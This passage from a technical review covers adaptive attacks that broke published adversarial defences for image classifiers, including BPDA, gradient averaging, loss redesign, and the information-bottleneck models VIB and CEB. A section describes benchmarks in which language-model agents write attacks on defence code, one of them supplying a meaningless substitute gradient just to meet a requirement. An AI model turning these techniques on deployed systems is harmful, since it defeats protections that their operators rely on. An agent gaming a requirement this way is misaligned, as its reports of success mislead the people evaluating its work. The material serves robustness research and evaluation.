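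Tramèr and colleagues found that people who propose a defence tend to copy an "adaptive" attack that defeated an earlier defence, without asking how to change it for their own. This helps explain why nearly all of the thirteen defences in the study had passed tests with attacks called adaptive, yet all thirteen lost accuracy to better attacks that needed no new techniques.

### From reading the code to a working attack

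One of the thirteen defences gives each class a binary code word, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the bits, and picks the class whose code word is closest to the networks' outputs. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so Tramèr and colleagues knew that the original attack had missed adversarial examples.

They looked for the cause in the source code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then through two logarithms, which together lose numerical precision. They removed these steps from the copy of the model they attacked and replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random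 starts for each, and kept any adversarial example found at any step of the search.

Researchers developed the other attacks in much the same way. The attacker reads the paper and the code, finds the component that stops the search, chooses a loss, runs the attack, studies the images on which the attack fails, and tries again. The attacker may simplify the model during the search, but the resulting images count only if they fool the original model.

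Even with a perfect search, an attack can fail if it uses a poor loss. Another of the defences uses ten detectors, one per class. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. Its developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. An attack that adds 4 to every score raises this loss from 3 to 7, but the true class still has the highest score, at 9.

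Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class t and maximised the gap between its score and the highest score of any other class. Once t had the highest score, they raised that score further so that the model would accept the image. They repeated this for every wrong class. With the rejection threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. For example, one detector rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change it. Its developers had tested it with an attack that optimised a sum of four losses, which is hard because progress on one can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier mislabelled with very high confidence, then used binary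 search to move it back towards the original image until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

### A substitute for the backward pass

When one layer has no usable derivative, the usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Let q be the layer that blocks the gradient, u its input and v = q(u) its output. The attacker chooses a differentiable function g that behaves roughly like q. The forward pass uses q, so the loss is that of the real model, but the backward pass uses the Jacobian of g:

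∇ᵤL ≈ J_g(u)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

From there, the gradient continues back to the pixels as usual.

In the rounded version of the four-input example, q is the rounding and u is (0.2, 0.1). The rounding makes the true gradient zero. If the attacker uses g(u) = u, the Jacobian of g is the identity matrix, and the gradient at the inputs is again (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75). The attack then takes the same step as it would without rounding.

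The result depends on how well g imitates q. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) compared substitutes on a defence that converts each pixel value into a row of binary digits. Fifty iterations of APGD reduced accuracy to 18.5% when g was the identity function, and to 3.7% when g was a small two-layer network trained to imitate the conversion. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA on arbitrary functions, because it works only if the function is already almost differentiable.

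An encoder that turns 784 numbers into 20 cannot be replaced with the identity function, whose output is always the same size as its input. The attacker has to either replace just the troublesome operation inside the encoder or train another network with 784 inputs and 20 outputs to imitate the whole encoder.

### Averaging over the model's randomness

For randomised models, the standard tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Write r for the model's random choices, such as the feature vector that a stochastic encoder draws. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all r, and the gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

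∇ₓ E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇ₓL(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) × the sum of ∇ₓL(f_r(x), y) over n random draws of r

Attacking ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, requires both tools. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image with a method that has no convenient derivative, and classifies the reconstruction. The original evaluation used PGD with BPDA and many random restarts. Restarts do not replace averaging, because each step still follows a gradient from a single random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, which reduced accuracy from 35% to 15% for the ordinary version and from 50% to 32% for an adversarially trained one. With adversarial training alone, the same architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the attack used in training did not average gradients and was therefore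 too weak to produce the worst adversarial examples.

The result also depends on what the attacker averages. A defence called Mixup Inference blends each image with several others and averages the logits. Its developers tested it by averaging several perturbations, each generated by an attack that handled the randomness poorly. Tramèr and colleagues instead passed the gradient through the whole blending step, so that each update took several blends into account. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

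Averaging gradients does not correct an unsuitable objective either. One detector rejects images whose logits change unusually under random noise, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had already tried PGD with EOT, which produces images that withstand noise, but PGD also makes the model abnormally confident, and this allowed the detector to identify the images. When Tramèr and colleagues instead used averaged gradients to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class, the detector caught none of the resulting images.

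### How far accuracy fell

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several of the defences. The budget is 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Main change to the attack | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code words | Removes unstable calculations | 57 | under 5 |
| Classification by nearest class centre | Moves features straight to a wrong centre | 24 | under 0.5 |
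| Diverse ensemble | Takes larger steps and more of them, adds a second attack | 48.4 | 0 |
| ME-Net | Averages gradients | 35 | 15 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Averages gradients | 50 | 32 |
| Mixup Inference on an adversarially trained network | Passes gradients through the blending | about 57 | 43.9 |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 55 | 37 |

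The three defences that kept more than 30% all include adversarial training. For Mixup Inference, nearly all the remaining robustness came from the underlying network.

Some of the falls in the table required no insight into the defence. For the diverse ensemble, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, raising the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. Only the last few percentage points required a different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the model's decision boundary towards the original. Evaluators who see a large drop after an "adaptive" attack should therefore check how much of it ordinary PGD would have achieved with enough steps.

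### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is the gradient-disrupting activation function from the earlier sections. It keeps only the k strongest activations in each layer, where k is unrelated to the number of features in an encoder. The networks that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept a tenth of the activations in each layer. The developers of k-WTA designed it to make gradients useless, and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

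They had run their gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. They had also tried adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if they start from different random weights.

Another problem was that the loss jumped up and down during a 400-step PGD attack, which seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the gap between the two highest logits while moving a clean image along a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant over tiny distances and jumped to a new level each time a different set of activations won. Several of these jumps occurred within a change of 0.1% of the input. An attacker can get past them by measuring the slope over a larger distance.

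Suppose, for example, that the loss along some direction is a staircase that rises by 0.01 after every 0.01 of distance. The derivative on each step is zero. But the loss 0.03 ahead is 0.06 higher than the loss 0.03 behind, and these two points are 0.06 apart, so the slope over the larger distance is 1. An attacker can estimate such a slope in all directions at once by adding random noise δ to the image and comparing the losses on opposite sides:

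g(x) ≈ (1 / σ²M) × the sum over M/2 random δ of [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ

Here M is the number of perturbed images and σ is the standard deviation of the noise for each input value.

Tramèr and colleagues used M = 20,000 and σ = 8/255, and took 100 steps. That amounts to two million perturbed images for each image attacked. (They write the estimate as an average of gradients at the perturbed images. Yao and colleagues identify the attack as NES, a method that uses only the model's scores, as the formula above does.)

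Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. A network of this kind had kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. As with ME-Net, the defence made adversarial training less effective, here removing nearly all of its benefit.

### A generative classifier with latent vectors

Another of the thirteen defences resembles the models in this report in structure because it predicts the label from a short random vector. For each possible class, an encoder computes the mean and spread of a distribution over latent vectors, the model's features. The classifier draws ten latent vectors per class. One decoder reconstructs the input from each vector, and another predicts the label. The score for the class combines the reconstruction error, the cross-entropy of the predicted label, and two probabilities of the latent vector. For CIFAR-10, the model's input is a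 set of features Φ(x) taken from an intermediate layer of VGG, a standard pretrained image network, rather than the image itself. A detector then rejects any input whose class probabilities look unusual.

The developers' attacks could not bring accuracy to zero on MNIST even with a budget of 0.5, although turning every image grey would have worked at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues tried more PGD steps and more latent vectors, without success. They then tried random perturbations, which reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand attempts per image.

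The sampling caused this apparent weakness to noise. The scores varied so much between draws that the model misclassified an unaltered digit in 5% to 10% of attempts. An attacker could therefore succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of an error, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one. Drawing more latent vectors would make the classifier steadier but require more computation.

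An attacker who wants an image that reliably fools the model therefore has to cause errors more often than the model makes them on its own. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms of the score and found that only the cross-entropy of the predicted label differed much between classes. They ran PGD on this term alone, using 100 latent vectors instead of ten to steady the gradient. The resulting images reduced the original model's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the altered MNIST images and 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

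They first tried to defeat the detector as well by minimising the quantity it measures, but this was slow and didn't work. Next they matched the label decoder's output to its output for a clean image of another class. On CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier and the detector together in 99% of cases. They then tried a simpler attack, applying feature matching to the VGG network alone to move Φ(x + δ) towards the features of a clean image of another class. This succeeded in 100% of cases. The latent vectors, decoders and detector made no difference because they depend on the image only through its VGG features.

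The MNIST model has no VGG network, and the best altered digits each had a 90% chance of fooling it. To find out whether the attack or the sampling caused the remaining 10% of failures, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed, so that the same mean and spread always gave the same latent vectors. The model's clean accuracy did not change, and the attack now succeeded every time. Evaluators can use the same test on a stochastic encoder to separate robustness from luck. They will underestimate robust accuracy if they count a single random misclassification as a successful attack, and overestimate it if they require an error on every draw.

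### Dummy classes and AutoAttack

AutoAttack became the usual test for new defences, but its losses assume that any label other than the true one is an error. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a type of defence for which this is false. The network has 2K logits for K classes, so each class, such as "cat", has a partner called a dummy class. During adversarial training, the network learns to put altered images of cats into the dummy class for "cat". A prediction of that dummy class is then counted as "cat", so the answer is still correct.

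Take a network with the two classes "cat" and "dog", and an image of a cat with logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dummy cat, 1 for dog and 0 for dummy dog. An ordinary attack compares the cat logit with the highest of the other three. It lowers the cat logit to 2 and raises dummy cat to 3, and by its own measure it has succeeded. But the network still answers "cat", and dog is as far behind the leader as it was before. A real success requires

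max(s_y, s_{y+K}) < the largest logit of any other class

where y is the true class and y + K is its dummy.

The new attack maximises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(s_y − s_{y+K})))

The weight α is close to 1 when the true class scores higher than its dummy and close to 0 when the dummy scores higher, so the attack mostly targets whichever scores higher. The constant c determines how abruptly the attack switches between them.

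At a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88.81% to 58.61%. The new attack reduced it to 32.01% after 100 steps, and to 29.52% after 1,000 steps that also targeted particular wrong classes. (A chart in the same paper gives different values, 56.80% and 26.42%, but the gap is just as large.) Tramèr and colleagues report more than 40% for plain adversarial training, which suggests that the dummy classes reduced robustness, although the two papers did not test the same models.

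The gap comes from adding the dummy class to the loss, which lowered accuracy by about 33 points. In the same experiment, an attack with the same step sizes, momentum and rescaled cross-entropy, but aimed only at the true class, left accuracy at 65.14%, so the search algorithm does not explain the gap. Neither does the number of steps, since AutoAttack used about 4,900. On five other networks with dummy classes, the full attack left accuracy between 10 and 26 points lower than AutoAttack did.

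### Ensemble everything everywhere

A single wrong assumption hid the adversarial examples in the dummy-class defence, but several obstacles combine to hide them in "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. The model makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and passes them together through one network. Linear heads at several intermediate layers each produce logits, which an operation called CrossMax combines. CrossMax subtracts the highest logit in each layer from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. It then takes the third-highest score for each class, so high scores from only one or two layers are not enough for the model to choose a class.

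In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the developers' code and strengthened their attack one step at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
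|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| With CrossMax replaced by an average during the search | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With gradients averaged over the model's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps, more random draws and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The standard deviations over the ten runs are between 1.4 and 4 points, so the difference between the last two rows means little. The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax. The attacker searched for adversarial images on this simplified model and then tested them on the real one. This worked better than searching on the real model directly, because CrossMax had made the search harder without removing the adversarial examples.

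An existing test would have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. When they ran the developers' original attack, it found one for only 60% of the images.

The developers had also offered as evidence of robustness that cat-like shapes appear when a blank image is changed without limit until the model classifies it as a cat, as happens with adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues had cited a similar property as one reason to believe that their attack on the ten detectors was close to the best possible. Zhang and colleagues show that this property is not a reliable sign of robustness, since this model has highly interpretable gradients but very little robustness.

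Their own first version erred in the other direction. The attack ran in stages, and the program measured the change in each stage from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program that does nothing else. An attack that exceeds the permitted size is not valid evidence, and this check becomes more useful as an adaptive attack gains more parts.

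### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence thoroughly. They cite an informal rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The dummy-class defence, for example, stops AutoAttack but isn't robust. However, the rule applies to fixed attacks, not to a program that can change its attack after studying the model.

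Yao and colleagues wrote such a program. It builds attacks from eight algorithms with adjustable settings, a range of losses, averaged gradients, and changes to the model such as BPDA or the removal of a layer. It first looks for the version of the model that is easiest to attack. Then it tries 64 combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more images, and continues until one is left. It repeats this search twice, each time on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, to produce a sequence of three attacks.

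On 10 of 24 defences, the program reduced accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong. Five of those 14 were highly ranked adversarially trained networks, with differences of at most 0.1 points. The program's advantage appeared mainly on defences with unusual components, which are also the ones that need an adaptive attack.

The program's attacks were weaker than those of human experts on two defences and stronger on a third. Yao and colleagues removed NES from the building blocks to see whether the program could find another way to break k-WTA. It lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed. On the detector that checks for noise and counts attack steps, it lowered accuracy to 3.07%, compared with 0% for the experts' attack. On the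 third defence, the developers' own adaptive attack had lowered accuracy to 31.6%, and the program lowered it to 26.87% when it could combine eight attacks instead of three.

The time allowed for each image can matter more than the choice of building blocks. For another k-WTA network, at a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and the program left 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, the program left 17.70%. At the default setting, two independent tools had therefore given similar figures that were both more than 45 points too high.

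The program can remove a layer only if the layer's input and output are the same size, so it can't remove the compressing layer of a low-dimensional encoder. If that layer masks the gradient, the program has to rely on BPDA or on attacks that don't use gradients.

A narrower kind of automation only chooses which attacks to combine, without changing the model. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, repeatedly add the attack that brings the largest improvement per extra iteration. In 29 cases, their ensembles gave a lower robust accuracy than the best evaluation known at the time. This saves the evaluator from tuning by hand, but it cannot produce a loss that none of the available attacks contains.

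Language models can in principle design adaptive attacks, because they can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. The models worked as agents that could run programs, look at the results and revise their attempts. An attack succeeded if it brought accuracy below half its clean value. In the preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. The later conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations for Claude Opus 4, and 87% and 37% for all the agents combined.

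The agents worked in four stages, and their success at each stage shows where they got stuck. Of the 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in a usable form and made 22 of those differentiable. A single gradient step produced adversarial examples for 13, and a full PGD attack succeeded on 11. Some obstacles had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

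Other failures involved the skill that adaptive attacks require. In one case, the agent got past a non-differentiable step by inventing a gradient that added up the input pixels, which met the requirement for a gradient but gave no useful direction. When a model's gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right way to fix them.

These results come from models that are more than a year old, and the jump from 21% to 37% took only months. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that fully automated methods could not invent new attacks. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that an AI agent has discovered new attack algorithms that outperform existing ones, although the targets were language models, not image classifiers. Automating adaptive attacks therefore looks possible, at least for attacks that recombine known techniques.

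As with any attack, an agent's failure is much harder to interpret than its success. Several defences in the benchmark already had published breaks, and giving the agents the paper that described the break did not noticeably raise their success rate. The threshold of half the clean accuracy also hides large errors. On the dummy-class network, where the true robust accuracy is below 30%, AutoAttack's 58.61% would count as a failed attack, and an agent that stopped at 44% would count as successful.

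## Why did information bottleneck encoders appear robust?

Information bottleneck encoders learn to discard input information that does not help predict the label. For several years they seemed robust without adversarial training, and in one experiment they outperformed an adversarially trained network. Stronger attacks later removed most of that apparent robustness.

### The objective and its variational form

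The objective uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. In 1999, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed choosing the features Z of an input X with label Y so as to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

The first term is larger when the features predict the label well. The second term penalises everything the features reveal about the input, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

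Nobody can compute either term exactly for photographs, because that would require the true probability of every possible image. The variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues introduced, replaces both terms with bounds that a computer can estimate from the training images. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every feature, then draws

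zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ · ηⱼ

where ηⱼ is noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise does not depend on the network's weights, so gradients can pass through μⱼ and σⱼ as usual. Training minimises

cross-entropy + β · Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The sum measures how far the encoder's distribution for an image is from a standard normal distribution. Its average over all images is an upper bound on I(Z; X), in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

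A feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, because it is pure noise. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for an image adds about 5.5 bits for that image. The penalty is therefore larger when a feature distinguishes one image from the rest more precisely.

At test time, the model can average its predictions over several random encodings or use the mean encoding without noise. Alemi and colleagues tried both in their tests with attacks and noticed no difference.

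### Little information is not the same as few features

VIB limits the number of bits in z, not the number of features. The best MNIST models spread the 10 to 100 bits over 256 features, an average of 0.04 to 0.4 bits per feature. On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues used 1,024 features. Increasing β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the information in these features from over 10,000 bits to about 45 and raised accuracy from 78.87% to 80.12%.

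A deterministic encoder with two features does not limit information the way a variational information bottleneck (VIB) does. An experiment with VIB can therefore test whether limiting information makes a classifier robust, but not whether using fewer features does.

Limiting information does not guarantee robustness either. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had high clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. An encoder could run this whole network and output only the predicted label. Its output would hold at most 3.3 bits, nearly all of them about the true label, so the encoder would be close to ideal by the information bottleneck objective. But it would have exactly the same adversarial examples as the original network.

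This is possible because mutual information is an average over the images that occur in the data. Adversarial examples almost never occur there by chance, so the encoder can handle them poorly with almost no effect on the objective.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) proposed a variant, CEB, based on the hypothesis that models fail to generalise robustly partly because they keep too much information about the training data. CEB penalises only the information about the input that the label does not already account for, written I(Z; X | Y). Since Z depends on the label only through the input,

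I(Z; X) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y)

Substituting this into the original objective gives (1 − β) · I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X | Y). Dividing by 1 − β leaves a single weight on the penalty, β / (1 − β), which is e^(−ρ) in CEB's notation. A lower ρ means stronger compression, and ρ = 0 corresponds to β = 0.5.

The two methods differ in how they approximate the penalty. VIB compares every image's distribution with the same standard normal distribution. CEB learns a separate centre m_y for each class y. In the version that Fischer and Alemi (2020) tested in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, the noise always has a standard deviation of 1, and the average penalty becomes

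(e^(−ρ) / 2) · ‖φ(x) − m_y‖²

where φ(x) is the encoder's output before the noise. Training thus pulls all images of a class towards one point. At test time, Fischer and Alemi removed the noise, so the classifier they attacked was deterministic and an attacker had no randomness to average over.

### What the first attacks found

Alemi and colleagues attacked their MNIST models with two methods, using the first 1,000 test images. The first method, FGSM, takes a single step. At ε = 0.35, it reduced accuracy to about 5% for an ordinary network and about 16% for a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. At ε = 0.5, these figures were about 1% and 5%. The VIB models did better than both, and their relative advantage grew with β, although all the models had clean accuracies above 98.4%.

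The second was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean change. It reduced both comparison networks to 0% accuracy, but VIB models stayed significantly more accurate over a fairly wide range of β. In a separate test, Alemi and colleagues tried to make the models classify ten handwritten zeros as ones. With a reasonably large β, the attack often found no solution within its iteration limit.

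That failure is a warning sign because an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. Here, a real picture of a one would almost certainly have been a solution.

The ImageNet results have the same problem. Alemi and colleagues tried to make each model label 30 photographs "soccer ball". They always succeeded against the ordinary models but failed on 13 of the 30 against VIB, even though every attempt produced some wrong label. The average Euclidean change to a photograph was 43.27 for VIB, compared with 6.45 for a deterministic model with the same structure.

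The bottleneck in that experiment was also only the last part of the encoder. A pretrained network first converted each photograph to 1,536 features, and only the layers after it were trained with VIB. An attacker could have tried to match those features to the features of a real soccer ball. If the match were close, the bottleneck would receive little information that distinguished the two images. Similarly, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked a generative classifier through its VGG features, its latent vectors made no difference.

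Alemi and colleagues averaged over the encoder's randomness, using 12 draws so that the attacker would get a consistent gradient and would not succeed through one lucky draw. A lack of averaging therefore does not explain why VIB looked robust.

### An advantage over adversarial training

Fischer and Alemi made the strongest claim. They trained 25 large CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different value of ρ. Training succeeded only when ρ was at least 1. They then attacked these networks with 20 steps of PGD and compared them with an ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

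Under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, many of the CEB models were more accurate than the network adversarially trained against that kind of attack. They had no adversarial training themselves and lost hardly any clean accuracy. The successful CEB models and the ordinary network had clean accuracies of 93.9% to 95.1%, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. Accuracy under attack generally rose as ρ fell, as expected if compression were the cause.

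The results under ℓ2 were stranger, because the adversarially trained network did worst. It kept only 45.7% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 66% and the CEB models kept more than 80%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new norm. But they had chosen the size of the attack by its effect on the adversarially trained network, so the same search may instead have worked less well on the other models.

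Their attack also had little room for error. Each of its 20 steps was 4/3 × ε/20, or about 0.53/255 at a budget of ε = 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value and takes three steps in the wrong direction ends up about 7.5/255 away, short of the 8/255 limit. This step size is enough for a model with steady gradients but may not be for one whose gradients keep changing direction.

Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's activations, from all the models in the main comparison. With it, CEB models rarely kept more than 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. This was harder to interpret at the time, because architecture can affect both real robustness and the quality of the gradients.

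The ImageNet tests used PGD attacks targeting random wrong classes, with a budget of 16/255. CEB raised a 152-layer network's accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 17.09%, but nearly every 50-layer model stayed below 1%, with or without CEB.

### The re-evaluation on MNIST

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi was one of the five researchers, so the group knew first-hand how the original models worked.

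For MNIST, they rebuilt the VIB model with 256 features and 12 draws, and trained ten copies with different random seeds for each β. The baseline was a deterministic network with the same structure and no regularisation. All models had clean accuracy between 98.2% and 98.9%.

FGSM again showed a large advantage for VIB, but the best β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, and using the means gave different results from averaging over draws. More importantly, some models kept more than 10% accuracy at ε = 0.5. An attacker can turn every image grey at that ε, which would leave accuracy no higher than 10%, so FGSM had missed adversarial examples.

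Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD on the models with β = 0.01, using ε = 0.2 and 40 steps of 0.01. These steps are just enough to move a pixel across the whole permitted range, from 0.2 below its original value to 0.2 above. As they increased the number of restarts, VIB's accuracy fell to zero.

The large effect of restarts shows that the gradients led to adversarial examples from some starting points but not from most. At ε = 0.1, restarts could make the VIB models less accurate than the deterministic baseline, so which encoder appeared more robust depended on the number of restarts.

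### Undefended networks with the same apparent robustness

For CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network as the main part of the encoder, followed by the layers from the MNIST model. They trained CEB models with several values of ρ, again with ten seeds each, and a deterministic network with no regularisation. They first attacked all the models with the usual 20 steps of PGD from a single starting point.

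Some of the deterministic models, which were not trained to be robust, scored higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network under this kind of attack. If a model without a bottleneck can get such a score, a similar score for a CEB model is not evidence that the bottleneck helped.

More restarts again lowered accuracy considerably. Korshunova and colleagues then ran three attacks in sequence:

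- APGD with cross-entropy, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
- MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at the wrong classes one at a time, with the margin loss and 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The deterministic models' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB models' accuracy varied widely from seed to seed, and the best model, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8%. This is far below the 44.04% that the network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack.

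Korshunova and colleagues also plotted the loss of the best CEB model around several test images. The loss was almost flat over large areas, whereas in adversarially trained networks it typically slopes smoothly. This flatness explains why attacks based on cross-entropy worked poorly.

The noise in CEB training may contribute to this flatness. Suppose the encoder maps each of two classes to a single point, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. To classify about 99.9% of the noisy vectors correctly, the two points must lie about 6 apart. The best possible head then gives each noiseless point a logit margin of 6²/2 = 18, just above the margin of about 17 at which cross-entropy starts to lose its gradient in 32-bit arithmetic. The model removes the noise at test time but keeps the large margin. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because PGD also gave misleading results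 on the deterministic models. They had trained for 1,000 epochs without regularisation, which can also produce very large margins.

### How much of the 15.8% is real?

Like any attack result, the 15.8% is an upper estimate. All three attacks in the sequence use gradients, and Korshunova and colleagues suspected that unreliable gradients might still explain part of the variation between models. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it would have been a natural addition on such a flat loss surface.

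The 15.8% is also the best result from many training runs, so an evaluator who trained only one CEB model could have got anything up to that figure, depending on the seed. Korshunova and colleagues had already excluded the runs in which training collapsed to random guessing, mostly at ρ = 1, the strongest compression they tried. The remaining models all had clean accuracies above 90%, so poor classification does not explain the spread. They suggested unlucky starting weights and the general difficulty of training these models as possible causes, but found no definite explanation.

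Still, some CEB models did clearly better than the deterministic baseline under the strongest attack, which had reduced every baseline model's accuracy to zero. The loss plots suggested that these CEB models might be robust to changes much smaller than 8/255. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that an information bottleneck alone is not a strong defence, and that their experiments did not settle whether it improves on an undefended network at all. They suggested combining it with adversarial training or with a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

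### A problem with two features

A trained bottleneck may use a fragile feature that the ideal bottleneck would ignore. Korshunova and colleagues showed this with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. x₁ lies between 0 and 10 if the label is 1, and between −10 and 0 if it is −1. x₂ has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, but always lies between −1 and 1.

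The sign of x₁ determines the label, so the ideal encoder would pass on exactly one bit and ignore x₂. An attack that changes x₂ by 1 would then cause no errors. But the VIB classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained also relied on x₂, and this simple attack caused errors.

For example, a classifier might predict the label from the sign of x₁ + 2x₂. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the sum is 1.4 and the prediction is correct. If the attacker lowers x₂ by 1, the sum falls to −0.6 and the prediction changes, although x₁ still gives the right label. Korshunova and colleagues did not know why VIB failed to ignore x₂, but they listed the training algorithm, the approximate objective and the conflict between its two terms as possible reasons.

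Even a better-trained encoder could rely on a feature that is easy to attack, because the objective does not favour features with wide margins over those with narrow ones. Suppose x₁ ranged only from −0.001 to 0.001. Its sign would still give the label with certainty, and mutual information does not depend on scale, so the ideal encoder would still rely on x₁ alone. An attacker could then flip the sign of x₁ with a tiny change, whereas the less accurate x₂ would be much harder to flip for most inputs.

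A second artificial problem has one reliable feature and 100 weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. VIB did seem to rely more on the reliable feature and looked more robust than a linear classifier, but only when the model sampled z rather than using the means. If a model appears robust only when it samples, an evaluator has to check whether the attack handled the sampling properly before attributing the robustness to compression.

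A similar dispute exists about the β-VAE, an autoencoder whose training includes the same kind of penalty on its features. An attack tries to make it reconstruct a different image from the one it received. As Korshunova and colleagues recount, Camuto and colleagues (2021) found that a larger β made the model more robust, while Kuzina and colleagues (2021) challenged this with different measures of success. Cemgil and colleagues (2020) had already argued that β alone is not enough, because the objective does not control what the encoder does with inputs unlike the training data, so they forced the encoder to be smooth.

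### Later defences and the attacks used to test them

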